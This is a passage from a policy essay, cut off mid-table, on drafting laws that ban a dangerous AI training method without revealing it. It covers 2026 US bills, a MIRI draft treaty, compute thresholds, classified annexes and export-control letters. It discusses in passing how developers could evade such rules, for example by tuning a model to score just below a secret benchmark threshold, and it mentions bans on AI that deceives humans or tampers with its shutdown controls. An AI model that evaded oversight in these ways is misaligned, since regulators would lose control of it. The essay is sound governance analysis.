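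The definition revealed almost nothing new, because biologists had discussed these outcomes for years, but it burdened the people who had to interpret it. The order works through grants, and violators can lose federal research funding for up to five years. A mistaken suspension is easier to reverse than a mistaken prison sentence, so an AI regulator could use equally broad wording to decide which runs must wait for review, but should hesitate to use it to define a crime.

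### The AI bills of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, attaches criminal penalties to a broad definition. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), had a lower threshold. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and those that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equalled people at many tasks without beating them at most would have met the earlier definition but not the later one.

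The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that the bill lists six, and that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

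Whether this bill would stop Method M depends on Z. If Z is help with designing a pathogen, the weapons trait covers the finished model. If Z is something the drafters did not foresee, a prosecutor has to argue that it "could lead to" superintelligence, and experts could easily disagree. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had set rules. If C is 10²⁴, a builder could carry out Method M at twice that size without triggering the pause. The ban on precursors would then apply only if the resulting model showed a listed trait or another that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill's advantage is that its text reveals nothing about A, B or C, and the traits it lists are familiar concerns.

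Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories already have. The bill's sponsors said in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. The article also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, also apply to reckless violations.

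The sponsors cite these abilities as reasons for the bill, so its effect on existing systems may be partly intended. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. According to Roll Call, Casar argued that no other industry sets its own limits on risk, and said that the bill would not pause all AI. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes one of them, an OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

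The criticism is still serious for a drafter. If Congress wants to ban existing models, it can say so plainly. If it doesn't, a list of traits those models already show leaves prosecutors to decide which companies to charge. The bill could reduce the problem by setting a threshold for each trait, such as the share of a research project that a system can complete alone, but a regulator would then have to either publish the test or restrict access to it.

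Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act combines a narrower ban with licensing. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary of the bill, which would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models and put independent auditors in every frontier laboratory. Khanna drew on talks with safety organisations, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and presented the bill as a response to "a civilizational extinction risk".

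The ban itself would not cover Method M unless Z involved self-improvement or tampering with controls. The licensing scheme could still stop it, because an agency that has to approve each frontier run can refuse one that applies A to B, and the statute doesn't have to mention either. This works only if the agency knows about Method M and the scheme covers the builder. If C is low enough for a small company, a law aimed at frontier laboratories may not apply to the run.

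### Classes of biological data

The clearest AI example of a rule based on a class of data comes from biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order only required reports, but a ban could use the same wording. That wording didn't reveal which sequences were most dangerous, though it also covered models for crop breeding and cancer research.

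Some developers have defined narrower classes themselves. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Outside researchers later found that further training on viral genomes restored part of the missing ability, so a ban that applied only to the original training run would be easy to evade. In February 2026 a group of scientists proposed in *Science* to sort biological data into "Biosecurity Data Levels". The tightest access controls would apply to the pathogen data most likely to give AI models dangerous abilities, and most other data would stay open.

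Restricting a class of data would suit Method M if B were a type of pathogen data, because experts already know that the category is sensitive. A ban would confirm what they believe without pointing to signal A. If B were something ordinary, such as chess games or weather records, restricting the whole category would affect thousands of harmless projects and make people wonder why it was dangerous. A data rule also has to cover model-generated data, since a builder could otherwise replace forbidden records with artificial ones that contain the same information.

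### When a regulator needs specifics

Legal scholars distinguish between rules, which settle in advance what is allowed, and standards or principles, which leave more to be decided case by case. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules make sense for conduct that happens often, such as driving. Very large training runs are rare, so a regulator could examine each one under a general principle. Jonas Schuett and colleagues recommend in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that frontier AI regulation should begin with principles under close supervision and probably become more detailed as regulators learn. For a dangerous method, the more detailed rules might have to be written in restricted text.

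Broad wording is enough when developers can recognise the danger without help. Someone who trains a model on pathogen data to design more infectious viruses doesn't need a list of forbidden training signals to know the work is dangerous. Broad wording also works when developers must get approval before a run, and when the first consequence of a mistake is an order to stop. Under those conditions, if the banned class is too broad, developers mainly lose time and pay fees.

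A regulator needs specifics when the danger would surprise a competent engineer. If nothing about A or B suggests Z, a purpose ban won't stop an honest laboratory from combining them, because the laboratory has no bad purpose. A result ban applies only after the model exists. A class ban might work, but only if the class is wide enough to hide the method and the regulator can tell which applications to refuse. The regulator's examiners therefore need the exact configuration, even if the public text omits it. Inspectors also need it to distinguish Method M from the other 479 combinations, and a court needs it before sending someone to prison for running Method M.

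## Compute thresholds and lists of permitted methods

A compute threshold limits the size of training runs, and a permitted list names the methods that developers may use. Either kind of public rule can stop Method M without describing what makes it dangerous, but both also stop a lot of harmless work.

### A limit on size

For Method M, a threshold might read:

> No person shall carry out a training run of more than T FLOP.

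If T is no higher than C, the compute threshold covers every run of Method M without mentioning A or B. Similarly, in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a figure they could publish without describing any warhead.

The rule also forbids every harmless run above T. Lawmakers have mostly used thresholds to decide who has extra duties instead. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it would not have banned such models.

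### Why a permitted list reveals less

Anyone who reads a prohibited list learns which methods officials consider dangerous, but a method may be missing from a permitted list simply because nobody has tested it or asked to use it.

Training signals in family F and data types in category G can be combined in 480 ways. If a prohibited list names Method M, a builder looking for the dangerous method has one combination to try. A permitted list of 240 combinations would leave the other 240 to test, which would take two years at ten small experiments a month.

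How well a permitted list hides Method M depends on how many harmless methods the regulator also leaves out. A list of 479 of the 480 combinations reveals Method M as clearly as a ban that names it. Even a short list can have a conspicuous gap. If it allows signal A with eleven of the twelve data types, engineers will wonder why the twelfth is missing.

Removing an entry is riskier than never listing it. In August 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA) changed its list of approved encryption algorithms and announced plans to move away from elliptic curve cryptography, which it had promoted for years. It cited progress in quantum computing, but Threatpost reported that cryptographers didn't believe this was the real reason. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) examined the speculation that followed, covering six theories according to Pomcor's *NSA's FAQs Demystify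 the Demise of Suite B*. The change therefore led people to look for a secret, although it didn't reveal what the secret was.

Removing a training method from the permitted list could reveal more, because a builder can test the removed method in a small experiment. A regulator could make the removal less informative by revising the list only on fixed dates and removing harmless entries along with the dangerous one. If it removed the entries for A with each of the twelve data types, a builder would have twelve candidates and need about five weeks to test them.

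Fewer people find out when a regulator refuses to add a method to the list than when it removes one, but a refusal can still hint that a method is dangerous, as an advance ruling can. A company that asks to add twelve combinations of methods and gets approval for eleven will suspect that the twelfth is dangerous, even if the regulator gives no reasons.

### How the draft treaty combines them

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, combines a compute threshold with a list of permitted methods. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, so it restricts far more than one method. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an Executive Council, and a technical body under the council would maintain the limits and the list.

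| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Less than a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, listed techniques only | One week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

One H100 chip performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen perform up to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, 10²² operations take about 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ take a hundred times as long, or about 730 days. These times assume that the chips never slow down or stop, and they would double if the chips ran at half speed.

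The treaty would require any cluster of more than sixteen chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it. It concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen chips.

A separate limit bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. It targets existing models, because 50 to 100 of them had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Governments can't stop people from using the many models whose weights are public, but they can prevent large modifications.

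For a run in the middle band, the developer must submit all its code and data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the facility, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on the treaty's permitted list, the AI Technique Whitelist. The technical body can pause a run that shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

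MIRI expects the list to allow algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect and exclude later ones. This would help keep dangerous techniques secret, because a technique's absence from the list shows only that it is new. But if A and B are both old, a run that applies A to B would use only listed techniques, so the list would not stop Method M. Inspectors would have to know about the danger and refuse the run. The treaty also allows them to tell the company to replace its data of type B, but that would reveal which ingredient mattered.

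The regulator could list combinations instead of single techniques. For F and G, it would have to decide on 480 combinations rather than 52 separate signals and data types, and real training runs have many more than two ingredients.

### Restricted research

Limits on computation weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes two years to train on sixteen chips could be trained on the same chips in 81 days after two years of progress, and in nine days after four. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

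Article VIII of the treaty therefore restricts research in four categories:

- improvements to general-purpose training that would significantly increase abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation required
- decentralised training that would allow development outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
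- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Some of these categories point to promising directions. Every laboratory already wants better training and cheaper chips, but an evader can also learn from the second category which approach the drafters think could defeat monitoring. An earlier version of the treaty, *Article VIII* from *If Anyone Builds It*, was more explicit because it restricted training methods optimised for consumer hardware and had a separate category for AI that doesn't use machine learning. The November text drops this separate category, but its notes still list several alternatives that governments might restrict later, including brain-inspired AI.

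The hints probably do little harm in a think tank's draft, but readers would take the same categories more seriously if governments adopted them after a classified review.

A Research Controls division within the technical body would later sort research into Controlled and Banned, and these decisions would reveal more. If the division moved a narrow topic from Controlled to Banned, researchers would know that something about the topic had alarmed it. The division would also answer questions about the boundary from researchers, companies and governments. Every member state would have a representative in the division, so a precise boundary would be hard to keep secret.

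In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. This allows a quick response, but it could also produce the worst outcome for secrecy. If the head banned research on a particular technique and China vetoed the extension, everyone would know which technique had caused the alarm and could work on it again after thirty days. An emergency cut in the threshold from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP would be safer, since builders would learn that smaller runs had become dangerous but not which ones.

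### Is computation a good enough proxy?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason before answering. It performs better when it uses more computation to answer, and a limit on training computation doesn't count that use. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

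Computation is also difficult to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat steps after a run fails. Companies would have a reason to choose the answers that kept them below the limit. The MIRI draft counts computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so a developer could apparently generate any amount of type B data without adding to the total.

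MIRI agrees that computation tracks ability only roughly, but points out that developers can estimate it before a run starts and outsiders can verify it. Article VIII is also meant to keep computation useful as a proxy by slowing improvements in training methods. A government that bans only Method M has no such provision, so C will probably fall as other researchers find ways to train with less computation, and the threshold will have to fall with it.

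Other researchers support thresholds for a more limited purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls them one of the best options for identifying models that need further scrutiny, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends updating them and combining them with other measures. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts disagreed about the role training compute should play. Like other broad wording, a threshold is easier to justify as a way to select training runs for review than as a ban.

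### Freezing research, and who decides

A permitted list that excludes new techniques will keep out better methods too. In a 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary here because methods and computation can substitute for each other. They hope to limit the damage by not restricting specialised work such as drug discovery.

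A freeze could also delay AI safety research, which may require studying stronger models. Scher and colleagues reply that early powerful systems might be unable to solve the safety problem or might themselves be uncontrollable, so relying on them would be "an irresponsible gamble".

These replies assume that the aim is to stop progress towards superintelligence. For a government worried only about Method M, the freeze is a drawback with no matching benefit. Such a government could instead let developers apply to use unlisted methods, although each refusal would reveal something about which methods it considers dangerous.

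Another objection is that Article VIII leaves the most important decision to the Research Controls division. The article gives no numbers for "significantly" and "dramatically", so the division would decide what they mean. Companies would press for a narrow reading, and researchers working near the boundary would have to ask the division before each project. The vague wording does keep sensitive details out of the public text, but it requires a division that can resist pressure, which the treaty's wording can't guarantee.

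The training limits require less interpretation. Under Article II, anyone who breaks them without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. Nobody has to prove their purpose, but the assumption would also apply to a developer who had only miscounted the operations.

### Would rival states comply?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign an AI treaty and cheat while the United States obeys it. They argue that computing time, model weights and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped the way missiles can. They would rather the United States deny its rivals chips and chipmaking equipment without a treaty.

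Export controls also require governments to know where chips go, so anyone who relies on them can't treat computation as wholly uncontrollable. Dodge and Hochberg recognise that enforcement is weak, and cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Their point about talent is stronger, because an engineer can take the recipe for Method M across a border without any hardware.

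Under the treaty, each of the two powers would use its own intelligence agencies to check the other, so neither would have to rely on trust. MIRI's *Summary* also describes penalties ranging from sanctions to targeted military action against facilities developing superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

A government could also misuse the powers needed to enforce the treaty, which include tracking where AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they consider the alternative worse. Without a treaty, they think perhaps one to ten people might control the first superintelligence.

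### Licensing the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies instead of particular models. A company would come under the law because of a characteristic such as its annual spending on AI research, as US law already does with banks and insurers. They leave open what the law should then require. If it required a licence, the rule might read:

> No company that spends more than S dollars a year on AI research may train a model without a licence. A licensed company must follow the conditions of its licence.

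This wording reveals nothing about A, B or C, and it contains no list that readers could search for gaps. The regulator can give the prohibition on Method M privately to the companies that need it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US firms developing frontier systems, so few companies would need to be told. A licence could also cover conduct that a limit on training runs misses, such as how a company protects newly discovered algorithms. The law would still work if developers found a way other than large training runs to make their systems more capable.

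As with Khanna's licensing plan, the weakness is that smaller companies may also be able to run a dangerous method. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same prices, 10²² would cost about $10,000 and 10²⁶ about $100 million. If Method M works only at 10²⁶ FLOP, a licensing law aimed at the largest developers would cover most of the companies able to run it. If it works at 10²² or 10²⁴, thousands of unlicensed companies could afford it, and the government would also need a rule that applies to everyone.

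## Classified annexes and notices served on single companies

A government that keeps the details of banned training methods out of its public rule still has to put them in a legally binding document. This can be a restricted annex that applies to everyone, or a notice served on the one company that needs to know. US agencies have often served notices on companies, including several to stop chip exports. There is little evidence of classified annexes that bind private firms in general, so anyone drafting one for AI would have little experience to draw on.

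### How a public rule can point to a secret list

The annex needs a statute to give it legal force, because classifying a method does not forbid anyone to use it. Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which sets the US rules on classification, lets officials classify information that the government owns, produced or controls if its release could damage national security. The order governs who may read and share that information. It does not make training a model an offence, and it does not apply to a company that worked out Method M by itself.

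Congress would therefore have to pass the public part of the split rule as a statute. The statute would also name the official who may add entries, state what that official must find before adding one, and set the penalties. Government scientists would draft the entry for Method M, and an official with the power to classify would mark it Secret and record the reason.

To deliver the annex, the regulator could send an officer to each company that plans runs above D. The officer would show it to employees with security clearances and collect a signed and dated receipt. Prosecutors would need the receipt to show what the company knew and when. A company with no cleared staff would have to rely on advance rulings.

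Every amendment to a classified annex has to reach the same readers as the original, and the law should specify whether a company may finish a training run that was lawful when it began. Fixed revision dates would help, as they do with a permitted list, if the regulator issues a new version even when nothing has changed and keeps the number of entries secret.

Congress already gives legal effect to secret text through its intelligence authorisation acts, which refer publicly to a classified schedule of spending limits for intelligence programmes. But the schedule binds government agencies, which have plenty of cleared staff to read it.

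### Which rulemaking duties fall away

A US agency must normally publish a proposed rule, accept public comments, and wait thirty days after publishing the final rule before enforcing it. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act waives all three requirements to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An agency can also skip publishing the proposal if it names the people affected and serves them personally, which suits a notice to one company. Neither exception removes the separate duty to publish final rules.

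An AI regulator could not safely rely on the military exemption, because AI developers are civilians. In *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary* (1995), a federal appeals court refused to apply the exemption to an Energy Department rule for guards at the Nevada nuclear test site because the guards were civilians who worked for a contractor. The foreign affairs exemption fits export controls better than rules on training runs inside the United States.

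Congress can remove the doubt by writing the waiver into the statute, as it did in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act exempts most export control decisions from the rulemaking duties and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court.

Without public comments, engineers outside government cannot warn the regulator that an entry also covers a common way of training translation models. The Commerce Department gets some advice of this kind on export controls from technical advisory committees, whose industry members hold clearances. A similar panel could read the draft entry for Method M, but its members would then know the method, and some would work for companies able to run it.

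### Why Congress has to be clear

An agency needs Congress's permission to fill in the details of a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court considered how much permission is enough. Congress had let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug without several of the usual steps when necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Prosecutors used one of these temporary bans against a couple who had made a stimulant called Euphoria. The Court unanimously upheld the arrangement, citing the limits Congress had placed on the Attorney General's discretion.

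An AI statute could copy those limits by requiring a written finding of imminent danger, making each entry lapse after a year or so unless the regulator renews it, and restricting the annex to training runs above a stated size. The drug orders in *Touby* were public, though, so the case supports letting an agency write the list but doesn't settle whether the agency may keep it secret.

Vague authority has also become riskier for agencies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A regulator that stretched an older law to cover Method M would have to persuade a judge that its reading was the best one. If it failed, it would already have disclosed the method to several companies, and the rule would no longer bind them.

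### Three lists from export control

CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated trade restrictions on the Soviet bloc, began work in Paris in January 1950. It had no treaty, and its members kept its early lists secret. They embargoed the goods on one list, limited the quantities they sold of goods on another, and only monitored sales of goods on a third. Each government then wrote the restrictions into its own export law.

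Under CoCom, traders could read their own country's regulations but not the agreement behind them. A British machine-tool maker that was refused a licence had trouble telling whether the committee required the refusal or London had chosen to be stricter. Nor could it easily find out whether a competitor in another member state would get an exception, because governments also negotiated exceptions in confidence. The United States pressed neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland to follow restrictions they had no part in writing. It is hard to say how much trade this prevented. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, publishes its control lists.

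CoCom's secret lists bound governments, and firms obeyed national law. That makes CoCom a weaker precedent for a classified annex, but a treaty on training methods could work the same way. States would privately agree on a list that included Method M, and each would then have to find its own way to enforce it at home.

The US Militarily Critical Technologies List illustrates the risk of compiling a detailed list. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress told the Defense Department to list the technologies most important to military strength, with an emphasis on design and manufacturing know-how. The department published an outline in 1980 and classified the full document. A precise account of which production steps were hardest, and which of them rivals lacked, would have shown Soviet buyers what to look for. Any annex with many entries would carry the same risk, because a thief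 who copied it would get the government's whole ranking of dangerous methods.

This list did not bind firms either. Officials were supposed to use it when deciding what to control and which licences to grant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that officials rarely used the list in export control decisions. By then the department had issued unclassified versions, so secrecy cannot be the only reason officials neglected it.

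The US Munitions List, the State Department's public list of military items that need an export licence, is closer to what a drafter would want. Its Category XVII covers classified articles and technical data not listed elsewhere, which binds private companies without revealing anything about the items. A company knows the category applies because its documents are marked classified, usually as a result of work under a government contract.

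The category therefore works only for people who already hold the secret and know it is secret. A laboratory about to try A on B would have no marked document showing that the method was secret. Airlines and nuclear plant operators follow unpublished security requirements, but the government already licenses them and knows where to send the text. The history of export controls offers no clear example of a government using a classified list to ban an activity for private firms in general and punishing those that engage in it.

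### "Is informed" letters

Served notices have a much longer record. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this "is informed" requirement as a confidential written notice. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that the duty begins at once, without public comment. The regulations also allow BIS to give notice first by telephone, if it follows up in writing within two working days.

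BIS used such a letter on 26 August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia without a licence. Nvidia told its investors five days later and said that about $400 million of expected quarterly sales to China might be affected. BIS published general rules on advanced chips on 7 October. For about six weeks, Nvidia was under a restriction that did not apply to every company able to make a similar chip, although its competitor AMD had also received a letter.

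| Letter | What it restricted | How outsiders found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022, Nvidia | A100 and H100 chips for China and Russia | Nvidia told investors after five days | General rules in October 2022 |
| November 2024, TSMC | Advanced AI chips for Chinese customers | Press reports the same month | New rules for chip manufacturers in January 2025 |
| April 2025, Nvidia | H20 chips for China | Nvidia told investors after six days | The government said in July that it would grant licences |
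| May 2025, Cadence and Synopsys | Chip-design software for China | The companies told investors within days | BIS lifted the restriction in early July |
| June 2026, Anthropic | Foreign access to two AI models | Anthropic announced it the same day | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

Outsiders learned of all five restrictions quickly, but the table could not include any letter that stayed secret. Publicly traded companies must also tell investors about events that seriously affect their business, which explains several of the rapid announcements. A private laboratory that had to cancel one training run might never mention it.

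The chip letters could name the restricted products without helping anyone build them, since Nvidia had already advertised the A100 and H100. A letter that banned training on signal A with data of type B would be more dangerous if the wrong people read it. The chip letters still show that a government can act first through private notices and write the general rule once it has worked out the wording.

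### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent the same kind of letter to the AI developer Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, the department ordered it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review.

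The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which Amazon had reportedly found. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or take the model down. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that the letter was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restriction.

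The letter allowed the department to act before anyone had settled those facts. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Speed is useful if a company is about to start a run of Method M, but a department acting without review can make a mistake. An AI statute could allow an immediate stop and require a second agency to confirm it within, say, a week.

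Commerce's legal authority was uncertain too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm called it unprecedented to use these provisions for a letter that covered foreigners from every country. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export.

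The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring foreigners' remote use of controlled technology under export law, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate such use. Rozenshtein found the letter's legal basis at least plausible, but wanted Congress to set proper standards and a defined process for restricting frontier models. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models.

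Export law would be an even weaker basis for banning Method M. It covers sending technology abroad and releasing it to foreign nationals inside the United States, so it could restrict telling a foreign colleague about the method. An American team that ran Method M on American chips and kept the model to itself would not be exporting anything. The regulator would need a new statute allowing it to serve notices about training runs.

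With that power, it could write a notice that gives away very little:

> You may not start or continue the training run described in section 4 of your application of 3 March. You may not carry out any other run that combines the data and the training signal described there.

If a company has already filed a description of its plans, a notice can ban a method by citing the relevant section of that filing, so a stranger who sees a leaked copy of the notice won't learn what the method is. If the company has filed nothing, the notice would have to describe the method, and might teach it to engineers who had never considered it. The regulator should therefore serve notices on companies that have already reached the method, and rely on the annex or advance rulings for the rest. A notice also binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with the same idea could carry on until it received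 its own.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is the closest current example of a public AI measure with a classified part, a structure similar to public text with a restricted annex. The scheme is voluntary and tests a model's cyber abilities regardless of how the developer trained it, so it is not a training ban.

Under section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, agencies develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Agencies must also design a framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners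 receive it, and help choose those partners. The section expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark. One likely reason is that publishing the tests would reveal which kinds of cyber attack the NSA worries about and how it looks for them. A developer who knew the threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. Individual decisions can still reveal the threshold, as advance rulings can. If companies disclose that the NSA designated a model scoring 80 on a public hacking test but not one scoring 70, outsiders can guess roughly where the threshold lies.

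Agencies had 60 days to finish the framework, and a White House official said on 3 August that they had met the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The framework is not classified, but the White House decided not to publish it. According to The Next Web, the same official told reporters that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark that includes no security reason for withholding the framework.

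Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents the next day, based on accounts from people briefed on meetings at the White House. The framework reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, companies would limit their employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

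The White House withheld the framework from the public. At the August meeting, it showed companies the text but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they had to work from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". In September, companies still had unanswered questions about how to contact the government, who would see their models and which models counted.

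A voluntary scheme can work despite that kind of confusion, because a company that misremembers the text faces no penalty. Under a ban, an engineer has to compare a planned run with the exact words of an entry, so the regulator would have to leave a copy in a secure room at the company or let staff return to read it. The regulator could also publish most of what Axios' sources found unclear, because contact details, deadlines and the names of the offices that review models would not help a hostile builder.

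### Objections to the secrecy

Critics object mainly that outsiders cannot judge a process whose terms they cannot read. On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Their letter called sharing the terms of the review a "fundamental responsibility" of government (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). One of the organisers, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had argued that secrecy shut out Congress, independent experts and the public.

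Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller companies not invited to the White House's meetings knew neither the thresholds nor which "trusted partners" would get early access to the strongest models. Many of these companies may never build a model that the framework covers, but they cannot confirm this themselves. Under a mandatory ban, the same arrangement would give an advantage to the companies that had seen the text, because their competitors would have to avoid a wider range of harmless work to be sure of complying.

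Others doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The Anthropic letter, which arrived ten days after the order, gives companies reason to think that refusing to cooperate would hurt them. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of users, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). But the order creates no penalty for declining, and a company can still release a model without the government's permission. The scheme therefore depends on pressure, which works mainly on American companies because developers in China have little reason to seek Washington's goodwill.

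Collecting information about unreleased models is itself a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding model details and data on cyber threats could attract attackers. A regulator that stored the annex with every company's application would be an even more attractive target, because the applications would show which companies were close to Method M.

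The legal group Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also asked for the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported on 15 September that the government had released 132 pages, but that they revealed very little. Democrats in Congress were still pressing the White House for answers in early October. The framework remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed points that were still unsettled, including which models it covered and who could read it.

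## Technical standards that only licensed operators may read

A regulator that licenses only a few companies can publish a general duty and give each licence holder the measurable details in a protected document. In the longest-running US example, the public rule requires nuclear plants to defend against armed attack, while the protected document contains details such as how many attackers to prepare for.

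### Protected without being classified

Reading classified information requires a security clearance, which can take months to get. US law also has several less restrictive categories for documents that are kept from the public but are easier to share with companies.

| Category | What it covers | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | National security secrets, including intelligence on terrorist groups | A clearance and a need to know |
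| Safeguards Information | Security details of nuclear plants | A need to know, an FBI criminal history check and a finding that the person is trustworthy |
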